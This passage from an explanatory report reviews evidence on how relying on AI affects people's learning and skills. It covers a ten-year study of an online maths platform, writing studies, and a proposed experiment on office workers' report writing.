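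NYU Tandon's summary, *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), nevertheless says that writers who strongly saw AI as a collaborator invested less in their skills. They did report investing less than writers who saw AI as both a collaborator and a rival, but the two groups differed in their sense of rivalry. Feeling threatened by AI may lead writers to practise more, or writers who care most about their craft may both practise more and resent the competition.

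### Effects over months and years

Short experiments can't show how years of daily AI use affect people. The largest long-term study so far, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen.

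In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, while ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no clear change. In separate placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. Faster reading or better teaching would have sped up supervised students too, so AI use is the most likely explanation.

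The researchers also looked at questions that tested, under supervision, whether students remembered earlier material. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, this would lower the figure to about 64%, though the true figure in this example could be anywhere from 57% to just under 70%.

This is the best evidence that the harm in Bastani and colleagues' experiment also occurs in ordinary study. But the researchers didn't know which students used AI, so they couldn't check whether heavier users forgot more. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, although a finding that students learn less on the platform is unlikely to help sales. The study also covers only mathematics, and it doesn't show that students lost skills they already had, because they may never have learned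 the methods.

There is little comparable evidence on writing. Kosmyna and colleagues held their sessions over four months, but each participant wrote only three or four essays. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review combining the results of many studies, found no significant difference in AI's effects between shorter and longer interventions. That doesn't rule out a gradual decline, because differences between groups of studies are hard to detect and a one-term course is short compared with a career.

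*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests how small effects could add up. Students who hand work to AI may become less able to do it themselves, which gives them more reason to use AI the next time. The paper proposes this "cognitive debt cycle" as a possibility but does not measure it. The cycle could also stop early, for example if a student has to write exam essays by hand, finds that she can't, and starts practising again.

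### Which uses help and which harm

The experiments link harm mainly to learners getting the answer or a ready-made summary instead of working it out. They link gains to seeing a good example of something the learner has just studied. Hints seem fairly safe, though most of that evidence comes from mathematics. The same chatbot can provide all of these, so the hours someone spends with AI are a poor measure of the risk.

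The evidence is worrying for Priya, the insurance trainee, because she skips the steps she most needs to practise, such as deciding what the figures mean. If she drafted each report first and then compared it with the chatbot's version, she might learn faster than she would without the chatbot. The evidence is less clear for her manager. The study of doctors suggests that experienced people can get worse without a tool they have become used to, but no comparable study has tested experienced writers before and after they started using AI.

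Researchers could have office workers write a report without help, using figures they hadn't seen before. They would then randomly assign the workers to use AI freely, use it only after finishing a draft, or not use it for reports at all. A year later, everyone would write another report without help. Those whose writing had got worse could then work without AI for a few weeks and take the test again. If they recovered quickly, they would mostly have been out of practice, and the remedy would be to write something themselves now and then.
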